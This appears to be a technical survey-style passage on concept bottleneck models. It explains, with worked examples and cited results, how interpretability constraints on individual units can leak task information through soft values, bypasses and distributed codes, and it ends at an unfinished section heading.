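# Do interpretability constraints on individual units keep a model's reasoning visible or move it elsewhere?

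## What is constrained, and what it would mean for the computation to move

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties with human names, then predicts its answer from those properties. For example, a bird classifier takes a photograph, outputs "black wings, hooked beak", and then outputs a species. Such a model has an interpretability constraint, which is a loss term, an architecture or a training rule meant to make individual parts of a network readable. Much of the interest in these constraints comes from fields like medicine, where doctors have good reason not to use a model if they can't check how it arrived at a diagnosis.

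A classifier that outputs "black wings, hooked beak" next to a species name may have used those two properties to choose the name. But it could also describe the bird correctly while choosing the species from something else, such as the colour of the legs or the forest in the background. The output would look the same in both cases, and readers would take the two properties as the reasons for the name. The accuracy of the list therefore cannot show whether it explains the answer.

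### Units, concepts and superposition

A unit is a single number inside a network that a researcher can read and change separately, such as the activation of one neuron. A concept is a human-named property, such as "has a red wing", that the constraint assigns to a unit.

Ordinary training doesn't assign concepts to individual units, and the resulting units are often hard to name. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which researchers call polysemantic, are especially common in language models.

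The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that its activations track) than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features, each either 0 or 1, and a single unit whose value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A later layer can read +1 as "only feature one is present", −1 as "only feature two" and 0 as "neither". This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of twenty, both occur in only one out of 400, so the unit can carry two features instead of one with few errors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements on their own. When features were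 common, the networks stored only the most important ones, each in its own direction. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above.

For large language models the evidence is less direct. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in them, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions. But a feature count is only as reliable as the extraction tool, usually a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. Barez, Wu and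 colleagues (2026) still list superposition as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

If the hypothesis is right, mixed units form because they lower the training loss. If a constraint forbade mixing in one place, training would still favor mixing elsewhere.

### The concept bottleneck model and its relatives

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. They took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label. The network through that layer is the concept encoder $g$, which turns an input $x$ into concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The rest is the task head $f$, which receives only those values and turns them into an answer $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$.

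There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, the head learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels, and the parts meet only at test time. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{concept}}$$

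where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the error in the answer, $L_{\text{concept}}$ measures the error in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda = 0$ the concept labels drop out and an ordinary network remains. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. The important difference is that under joint training, mistakes about the species also change the encoder, so the concept values themselves shift in whatever way helps to name the species.

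Koh and colleagues tried all three on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts.

| Training | What the head learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint ($\lambda = 0.01$) | Predictions of an encoder that is still learning | 19.9% | 3.1% |
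| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (from a linear readout fitted afterwards) |

It also matters whether the head receives hard or soft concept values. Hard values are 0 or 1, while soft values are real numbers, such as probabilities or the raw scores behind them. The sequential and joint bird models used raw scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual view of the trade-offs between training methods. Joint training tends to be the most accurate, but its concepts can drift from their intended meanings. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their labels, but the head learns from clean labels and then has to work with noisy predictions. Sequential training falls between the two.

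Other constraints need no concept labels, or use them differently. Disentanglement penalties push units to vary independently, so that each one tracks a separate factor in the data. Selectivity penalties change the loss according to how strongly single units favor particular classes. Sparse-activation methods let only a few units be active at a time. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the largest activations in certain layers and has neurons that mostly respond to one thing each. Sparse-weight methods remove most connections between units, so each unit has few inputs to trace. Barez and colleagues classify both kinds of sparsity as interpretability by design.

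### Four places the computation could go

"Relocation" is a metaphor here. It means that something the constraint does not cover carries information that determines the answer. In the bird classifier, the constraint covers how well each unit matches its label and very little else.

The pressure is greatest when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out information the task needs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. Training can then encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, and a clinician who corrects the grade would unknowingly alter that hidden information too.

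Papers use the term leakage for extra detail inside a concept's real-valued output. A "black wings" value of 0.91 and one of 0.97 both mean yes to a reader, but the head can use the difference as a signal. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) explains why such differences carry information even when the model wasn't trained to encode it, which is why sequential training does not remove leakage. The score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also reflects where the input sits among the rest of the data.

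Joint training makes it much worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) showed this with models that graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. Each model had only one concept, so almost everything relevant was missing. A head that received the concept's true label had a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not far from the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so the one unit evidently carried much more information than the concept it was named for. The sequential and independent models stayed close to the true-label figures.

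An obvious check is to round soft values to 0 or 1. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) fed models rounded versions of their own concept predictions. Accuracy dropped when software had chosen or labelled the concepts, even though rounding did not change whether any concept counted as present or absent. They attribute the drop to losing the extra detail in the soft values. Some of it may instead occur because the head was trained on soft values rather than rounded ones.

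The second possible location is an explicit bypass, a route from input to answer that does not pass through the named concepts. The head becomes $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is unlabelled values computed from the input. Designers usually add a bypass on purpose because a head that sees only an incomplete concept set can lose a lot of accuracy, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out. Inspecting the architecture reveals a bypass, but not how much of the decision goes through it. Koh and colleagues warned that a bypass also prevents clean edits, because a user may switch off "hooked beak" in the concept list while the bypass still carries information about the beak's shape.

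Information can also sit in patterns spread over many small activations. This matters most for constraints that favor a few large activations, because a researcher who looks only at the large ones will miss a faint pattern over hundreds of others. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues designed an activation function that shrinks spread-out patterns. A later step rescaled the result, and they came to suspect that this rescaling let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations".

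Finally, information can lie along directions that don't align with any single unit. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two units. At first each feature has its own unit, so the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Both units now respond to both features. Unlike in superposition, there are no more features than units, and reversing the rotation recovers the features without error. So a measure of how cleanly each unit responds to a single feature can change a great deal while the information available to the next layer stays the same.

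These routes can combine. In a bottleneck with 112 soft concepts, departures from the expected values could each be too small to notice but together form a direction that encodes the species.

### Three claims that sound like one

Calling the bird classifier interpretable can mean any of three things. The first is that the unit predicts its concept, so the "hooked beak" value is high when the beak is hooked. The second is that the answer depends on the unit, so changing the "hooked beak" value would at least sometimes change the predicted species. The third is that the answer depends only on such units. Units are faithful, meaning they account for how the model reaches its answers, only when all three hold.

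A concept-accuracy score measures only whether a unit predicts its concept. The clearest example of this limit is a multi-task network from Koh and colleagues, which predicts concepts and species as two separate outputs from shared layers. Even if its concept predictions were perfect, editing them would not change the species prediction, because neither output feeds into the other. This network had the lowest species error they measured on the bird photographs, 16.2%. The same thing can happen in a model called a bottleneck. Skirzyński and colleagues describe one, the energy-based ECBM, that predicts the label from its encoding of the image until somebody intervenes on a concept.

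Concept accuracy is even weaker evidence in the bird data. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species, which gave every crow the same wing colour. A network could therefore score perfectly on concepts by recognising the species first and deriving the attributes from it, the reverse of the order the architecture suggests. Consistent with this, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the pixels that mattered for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both joint and independent models. They also acknowledged that existing methods for tracing a prediction back to pixels may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the finding is only suggestive.

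A model's answers can also depend on its concept units when those units are inaccurate. Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with very little weight on predicting the concepts. Its grades depended on the concept units, but replacing the predicted values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

In a strict bottleneck, the answer depends only on the units, since the head has no other input. But the architecture does not guarantee that the answer depends only on the concepts, which is what a reader wants. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the training objective requires each unit to contain its concept but does not prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

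Researchers test for dependence by changing something inside the network. In an intervention, they set a concept's value and see how the answer changes. In an ablation, they remove a unit or connection, by setting it to zero or to an average value, to see what depends on it. If changing "hooked beak" changes the predicted species, the prediction depends on that unit, but it may also depend on the forest in the background. To rule that out, researchers have to hold the concepts fixed, vary everything else about the input, and check that the answer stays the same.

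Concept accuracy and the benefit of correcting concepts can also rank models differently. Among the bird models of Koh and colleagues, the joint model had the lowest concept error, but correcting concepts by hand helped the independent model more. This may be partly because the joint model's head used raw concept scores, so a correction had to pick a somewhat arbitrary score to stand for "yes". When they connected the head to probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

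## What theory says a constraint can guarantee

Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers pass 112 concept values from the encoder to the task head. Whether those values could also encode the bird's species depends on how much information they can hold, which information theory gives a way to measure.

### How much a unit can carry

The mutual information between two quantities $A$ and $B$, written $I(A;B)$, is the average amount by which learning $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. It is zero when the two are independent. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so identifying one of 200 equally likely bird species takes about 7.6 bits.

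A hard concept is either 0 or 1, so $k$ hard concepts have at most $2^k$ combinations and carry at most $k$ bits. Two of them, such as "black wings" and "hooked beak", have four combinations. A head that receives only these two concepts can predict at most four different species, so its accuracy is at most 2%, however long the training runs. Telling all 200 species apart takes at least eight hard concepts, since $2^7$ is only 128 and $2^8$ is 256.

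Real numbers have no such limit. Suppose a network numbers the species from 1 to 200 and gives "black wings" the value $1 - s/10{,}000$ if species $s$ has black wings, and $s/10{,}000$ if it doesn't. Every value rounds to the correct answer, but each species has its own value (black-winged species 37 always gets 0.9963). Even a linear head can decode these values. It gives each species $t$ the score $2v_t v - v_t^2$, where $v$ is the value it receives and $v_t$ is the value for species $t$. The species whose value is nearest to $v$ gets the highest score, so one soft unit is enough to identify any of the 200 species.

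The code also produces little concept loss. This loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and here it averages about 0.01 per photograph. By comparison, a head with no information about the species has a task loss of $\ln 200$, about 5.3. The claim of "no ceiling" holds only for exact real numbers. A computer typically stores a value in 16 or 32 bits, and any noise in the encoder reduces the usable number further, but 16 bits is still twice the number needed to identify the species.

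Adding more soft concepts makes such codes easier to find. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) discusses classifiers built on CLIP, a network that maps images and phrases to vectors in a shared space. Each concept's value measures how closely the image's vector matches the vector of a phrase. Once there are as many phrases as the space has dimensions, and their vectors are linearly independent, these values completely determine the image's vector. A linear head can then do anything it could have done with the vector itself. Wang and Paschke cite earlier findings that such models stay accurate even with random phrases unrelated to the task. Their design arranges the classes in a decision tree and uses only a small set of concepts at each branch.

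Hard concepts can still leak information, because 112 yes-or-no values can hold up to 112 bits. If every value matched its label, the values would carry only the labels. But the encoders of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of concept values wrong, which is three or four per photograph, and there are 227,920 ways to choose three concepts out of 112. In principle, the pattern of mistakes could carry more than enough information to identify the species. Even accurate hard concepts can carry more than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues found that on images of handwritten digits, a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the data.

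Parisini and colleagues nevertheless treat hard models as free of leakage by construction. They mean models with independent training, whose head was never trained on the encoder's mistakes and so can't have learned to extract information from them. The guarantee depends on both rounding and independent training.

### Incompleteness and leakage, defined

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct answer and $C$ the full list of true concept labels. A concept set is incomplete when

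$$I(Y;X \mid C) > 0$$

where the bar means "given". In words, somebody who already knows every concept label could still learn more about the answer by looking at the image. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, note that concept bottleneck models implicitly assume the opposite, that the labels make the image superfluous.

Suppose two yes-or-no concepts split the 200 species into four groups of 50. Knowing both labels leaves $\log_2 50$, about 5.6 bits, of uncertainty about the species. If the photograph always determines the species, then $I(Y;X \mid C)$ is 5.6 bits. A model that names every species correctly must get those bits from the photograph by some route other than the true concepts. More generally, if a model outperforms the best possible head working from true concept labels, its answer depends on information beyond those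 labels. This is why the single-concept knee models of Margeloiu and colleagues were such clear evidence of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from the same logic that an accurate model needs some leakage, since real concept sets are nearly always incomplete.

Leakage has two standard forms. Write $C_i$ for the true label of concept $i$ and $\hat{C}_i$ for the value that the network computes for it. Task leakage means that the computed value tells more about the answer than the label does:

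$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

Inter-concept leakage means that it tells more about some other concept than the label does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j), \quad i \neq j$$

If half of the 200 species have black wings, the true label carries one bit about the species. A unit using the code above carries all 7.6 bits, so its task leakage is 6.6 bits. Leakage is measured against the true label because concepts legitimately carry information about the answer and about each other. For example, a hooked beak is evidence that a bird is a hawk. Parisini and colleagues define inter-concept leakage slightly differently, comparing two computed values with each other rather than a computed value with a label.

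Both definitions look at one or two units at a time, so they can miss information carried by a combination of units. For example, a network could pass on a hidden bit by adding a random bit to one unit's value and adding a second bit, which indicates whether the random bit equals the hidden one, to another unit's value. The two units together would then determine the hidden bit, though neither alone would carry any information about it. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this gap by treating all the computed values jointly. Their measure is $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C)$, the information that the whole set of values adds about the answer when all the labels are already known.

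A measure of what the concept values contain cannot detect information that never enters them, so a low leakage score is reassuring only for a model whose answer has to pass through the units. Skirzyński and colleagues computed per-unit leakage scores for several designs, including the ECBM, which bypasses its concepts when it predicts the label. Its task leakage was only 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it can predict the label without putting extra information in its concept values.

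### The penalty that ordinary training lacks

Almudévar and colleagues object that ordinary training lets a unit carry more than its concept, and an equation shows where the gap lies. Let $Z_j$ be the unit assigned to concept $C_j$. Since the network computes the unit's value from the input alone, the information in it splits into two parts:

$$I(Z_j;X) = I(Z_j;C_j) + I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$$

The first part is information about the concept. The second is everything else that the unit carries about the image. Minimising the concept loss increases the first part. Nothing in the ordinary loss is there to reduce the second, and the task loss increases it whenever the extra information helps with the answer. (A loss that pushes every "yes" towards exactly 1 does discourage variation slightly, but the 0.01 in the example above shows how weak that pressure is.)

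Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, they fix a target $t_j$ for the unit, which is 3 when the label is yes and −3 when it is no. The encoder computes a value $f_j(x)$ from the image and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A new loss term then compares two distributions: the one the unit has for this particular image, and the one it would have if it depended only on the label. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Since both are bell curves of equal width, it reduces to the squared distance between $f_j(x)$ and the target, up to a constant factor. The full loss is

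$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j} + \gamma \sum_j \left(f_j(x) - t_j\right)^2$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. Two black-winged birds of different species now share the target 3, so any difference between their values adds to the loss, and the noise drowns out small differences that survive. Almudévar and colleagues prove that the divergence is an upper bound on $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$. If it reached zero, the unit would carry its concept and nothing more.

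To test this, they left relevant attributes out of the concept lists of five image datasets. They then trained classifiers to guess each missing attribute, once from the true concept labels and once from the labels plus the unit values. The difference measures the share of uncertainty about the attribute that the units remove.

| Dataset | Missing-attribute information in units, no penalty | Same, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, no penalty | Same, strongest penalty |
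|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (synthetic objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (synthetic rooms) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (the bird photographs) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animal photographs) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the synthetic images, the penalty removed the missing attributes entirely and accuracy collapsed, as expected when the concepts are incomplete. An autoregressive variant of the bottleneck, which rounds its concepts before passing them to the head, reached only 24.2% and 29.7% on the same two tasks, so the concepts alone evidently can't support much higher accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from information that its concept labels did not contain.

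The results were least encouraging on CIFAR-10, where even the strongest penalty hardly reduced the missing-attribute information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images. One possible reason is that the networks predicted only about 85% of the concepts correctly, so their errors could still carry a lot of that information.

The weakest penalty on Shapes3D shows why a low score can mislead. The units removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the missing attributes (floor and wall colour), yet the model named every shape correctly. Its concepts alone would have given about 30% accuracy. The units most likely encoded the shape more directly, which a test for floor and wall colour would mostly miss.

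The ordinary bottlenecks also kept information irrelevant to the task. Their units removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position in MPI3D and 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation in Shapes3D. With the penalty, both figures fell to zero at every strength. This fits the argument well, because without a penalty nothing in training pushes the units to discard irrelevant information.

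Unlike the penalty, rounding keeps missing-attribute information out of the answer without removing it from the units. In MPI3D, the autoregressive variant's units held as much of this information as the ordinary bottleneck's (28.2%), although the variant's poor accuracy indicates that hardly any of it reached the answer. Reading the units themselves therefore requires something like the penalty.

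Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. Choosing $\gamma$ is harder outside an experiment, because nobody has labels for the missing attributes. Almudévar and colleagues suggest measuring how well the units align with the known concepts instead.

The fixed targets also help with interventions, because correcting a concept to "yes" just means setting its unit to 3. Ordinary bottlenecks usually use the unit's 95th percentile, which Almudévar and colleagues criticise as having no basis in probability theory. Correcting several concepts sometimes made ordinary bottlenecks worse, and models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections. All methods did about equally well on the animal photographs, where little information had leaked to begin with.

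*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises $I(X;\hat{C})$, all the information that the concept values carry about the input, while rewarding what they carry about the answer. Accuracy mostly rose. A jointly trained soft model went from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, another dataset of labelled objects, although several models lost a little on the animals. The paper also reports less leakage. But the objective still rewards hidden information that helps with the answer, and mainly removes information that doesn't. That probably explains why it improves accuracy, while the similar-sounding penalty of Almudévar and colleagues reduces it.

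### Complete concepts with a head that is too simple

A complete concept set removes one reason for information to take another route, but the head must also be able to compute the answer from the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) illustrates this with the exclusive or, $y = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concept set is complete here because the two concepts determine the answer.

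A linear head computes $w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b$ and answers 1 if the result is above zero. To get all four cases right, it needs $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$ for the two cases where the answer is 0, and $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$ for the two where it is 1. Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. These can't both hold, so a linear head gets at most three of the four cases right.

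A bypass solves the problem. Debot and Marra describe a network that sends "$c_1$ and not $c_2$" and "$c_2$ and not $c_1$" through unlabelled units, so the head only has to check whether either is on. One such unit is enough, because if $z$ stands for "$c_1$ and not $c_2$", then $y = 2z - c_1 + c_2$ in all four cases. Training therefore rewards a bypass that carries a combination of concepts the head can't form, even though that combination adds no new information about the input.

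Removing the bypass doesn't remove the temptation if the concepts are soft. The following values all round to the correct labels, and a linear head that adds them up and answers 1 above 1.3 is always right:

| True concepts | Correct answer | Soft values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1, 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0.4, 1 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |

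Here the encoder does the computation intended for the head and passes on the result in the decimals of its outputs. This is a problem for designers, who often choose a linear head because people can read its weights.

Debot and Marra saw the same conflict when they trained models to add two handwritten digits. The digits determine the sum, but models that could combine concepts only linearly were either accurate and heavily dependent on the bypass, or independent of it and very inaccurate. More flexible heads could do the task from the concepts alone, but they still used the bypass a good deal when trained only for accuracy. Complete concepts and a head flexible enough to use them therefore remove the need for a bypass, but don't ensure that the network won't use it.

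### Right answers from concepts with the wrong meanings

A model with hard concepts, no bypass and no extra information can still go wrong, because its units may not mean what people take them to mean. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines a shortcut as a relabelling $\alpha$ of the concepts that leaves every answer unchanged, so that $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$, where $\beta$ is the rule that turns concepts into an answer.

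Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The network gets the images and the final answers but no labels for the digits. It could learn to recognise all ten digits, or it could call every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", since that never changes whether the sum is odd. Both solutions give perfect answers, so no amount of such data favours the intended meaning.

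A network has many more possible shortcuts when it also learns the rule. With digits restricted to 0 through 4 and the correct rule fixed, Bortolotti and colleagues find 64 shortcuts, using a count that Marconato and colleagues derived in 2023. When the rule is not fixed, about 100,000 combinations of wrong concepts and wrong rules fit the data.

They also prove when the intended concepts are identifiable, meaning that the data leave no other option. The theorem needs several conditions:

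- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- The head never gains confidence in an answer by mixing concept combinations that point to different answers.
- No shortcut exists in which each true combination of concepts maps to one definite combination of learned concepts, and each of those to one definite answer.

Under these conditions, every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended concepts, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them or exchanging 0 and 1, and its head compensates for those changes. The last condition is the hardest to meet because it depends on the task and on which examples are in the training data.

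The experiments agree with the theorem. When the task was to add two digits, which allows no shortcuts, a bottleneck without concept labels had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.98 for its answers and 0.99 for its concepts. On the odd-or-even task, the same kind of model scored 0.90 for answers and 0.09 for concepts. A different system with the correct rule built in scored 0.99 for answers and 0.43 for concepts.

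Most concept bottleneck models train on concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues note that labels for every concept rule out wrong concepts, but the head, which computes answers from the concepts, can still be wrong. In one experiment, the training data included pairs of digits that were even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but none that were even-odd. A head can fit those pairs by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, but this rule fails on even-odd pairs. Without extra supervision, the bottleneck's answers scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs in the training data and 0.01 on even-odd pairs. Labels for all the concepts raised the even-odd score to only 0.40. It reached 0.97 when the head also trained directly on true concepts paired with answers.

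Concept labels are therefore useful partly because they rule out alternatives that the answers alone do not. Finding meaningful units without labels is harder, and there is an impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement.

### From possible to actual

Theory can show that relocation is possible and that the training loss rewards it, but neither fact determines how often it happens. Training may never produce a code as delicate as $1 - s/10{,}000$, because it proceeds in small steps and a code doesn't lower the loss until the head can read it. Conversely, the units in MPI3D kept the vertical position of objects even though the loss didn't reward it, and the flexible models of Debot and Marra used a bypass they didn't need.

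In practice, researchers can calculate quantities like $I(Y;X \mid C)$ exactly only for data they have generated themselves. These quantities depend on the full distribution of inputs and answers, which nobody knows for photographs of birds.

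## Constructed tasks where the right answer is known

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can calculate the best score possible using only the true concept labels. They can then use a model's score to detect leakage without looking inside the model.

### Odd or even, without the digits

Mahinpei and colleagues built a test that later researchers keep returning to. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were then false for every image, so their labels contained no information about the answer. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a head given only these labels would be right 50% of the time.

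The model was trained sequentially, so the task had no influence on the encoder. A head that received the encoder's two probabilities was still right 69% of the time, which means the useful information was a by-product of learning two irrelevant concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues had linked leakage to joint training, which this model did not use.

A concept's probability carries more information than its yes-or-no label because it also reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with four clusters of points in a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is true for the upper two clusters. The correct answers, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so each half of the plane contains one cluster of each answer and the concept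 label doesn't help predict the answer. If the encoder converts height $h$ into a probability using $1/(1+e^{-h})$, the cluster centres get 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. All four round to the correct concept label, but a prediction head can still get every centre right by answering 1 near 0.27 and near 0.88. In the experiment, where the points were scattered around their centres, accuracy was 85.6% with probabilities and 49.5% with rounded values.

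Something similar happened with the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found the single direction along which the images varied most. An image's position along that direction was enough to predict whether the digit was odd or even 86% of the time, and both concept outputs correlated fairly closely with that position (−0.72 and −0.67). The outputs therefore gave the head an approximate measure of position along a direction that happened to separate odd digits from even ones.

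Lockhart and colleagues repeated the parity test with a much simpler head, which takes a vote among the three most similar training examples. It scored 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% with rounded values, so the result doesn't depend on a particular kind of head.

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) attribute the leakage to domain shift, meaning that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. They propose a model that rejects unfamiliar inputs. The explanation fits their version of the experiment, in which the encoder learns from 4s and 5s and then processes the other digits. It fits the original less well, because the training and test images in that experiment contained the same kinds of digit. The four clusters don't involve a shift either.

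How much information leaks can depend on choices unrelated to the concepts. In another task from Mahinpei and colleagues, a head that received the true labels of three concepts was 74.5% accurate, and a network that received the raw inputs was 99.3% accurate. A sequential bottleneck reached 95.9% when the encoder passed on raw scores, but 89.5% when it squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1. Neither bottleneck accuracy measures how well the three concepts explain the task.

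### A majority vote with one concept missing

In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, unlike in the parity test, training rewarded the encoder for helping with the task. They drew three independent numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and gave the network seven scrambled functions of them as input. The concepts are "$x$ is positive", "$y$ is positive" and "$z$ is positive", and the answer is yes when at least two of them are true.

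They then left out the concept for $z$. The true labels for $x$ and $y$ leave four equally likely cases:

| $x$ positive | $y$ positive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Always yes |
| Yes | No | Yes half the time, depending on $z$ |
| No | Yes | Yes half the time, depending on $z$ |
| No | No | Always no |

They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best a head can do here is to put the first case at the top, the two mixed cases together in the middle, and the last case at the bottom. Half of the "yes" examples come from the mixed cases, and so do half of the "no" examples. A random pair therefore has a one-in-four chance of consisting of two mixed examples, which tie. All other pairs are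 in the right order, so the AUC is

$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = 0.875$$

A network that received the two true labels reached exactly this figure. Its accuracy was 75%, which is also what the four cases allow. (An appendix to the paper puts the maximum at about 83%, which is too high.)

The jointly trained bottleneck, with one unit for $x$ and one for $y$, reached an AUC of 0.999, so information about $z$ must have passed through those two units. A very simple code could do this. Each unit outputs 0.6 if its own concept is true and 0 if it isn't, and both outputs increase by 0.3 when $z$ is positive. Each output still rounds to the correct label for its unit's own concept. The two outputs add up to 0.6 times the number of true concepts among the three, so a head that answers yes when the sum is above 0.9 is always right.

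To see what the real units contained, Mahinpei and colleagues checked how well each one predicted the sign of $z$ in the two-unit model, a model with all three concepts, and a model with a spare, unlabeled third unit.

| Model | AUC for $z$ from the $x$ unit | From the $y$ unit | From the third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 |
| $z$ missing, two units | 0.75 | 0.74 | none |
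| $z$ missing, spare unit | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

An AUC of 0.75 for $z$ is the most that a unit can reach if it also ranks its own concept perfectly. If one example has positive $z$ and another has negative $z$, they differ in the sign of $x$ half the time. The $x$ unit then has to order them by $x$, which is right for $z$ only half the time. Even if the unit orders all the other pairs correctly, the total is $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2} = 0.75$. The code above gives exactly this value. The real units predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so they were nearly as informative about $z$ as they could be while predicting those concepts so well.

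Some mixing occurred even in the complete model. Its $x$ and $y$ units predicted $z$ with AUCs of about 0.65, whereas pure units would have scored 0.5 because the three concepts are independent. A heavy weight on the concept loss reduced the model's accuracy considerably, as one would expect if it blocked the hidden information.

The spare unit did not reliably encode the missing concept, $z$, with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. However, an AUC of 0 means a perfect ranking in reverse order, and training doesn't determine the sign of an unlabelled unit, so this wide spread may include runs in which the spare unit encoded $z$ with its sign reversed. The $x$ and $y$ units still carried a good deal of information about $z$.

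### Uncorrelated units can still share information

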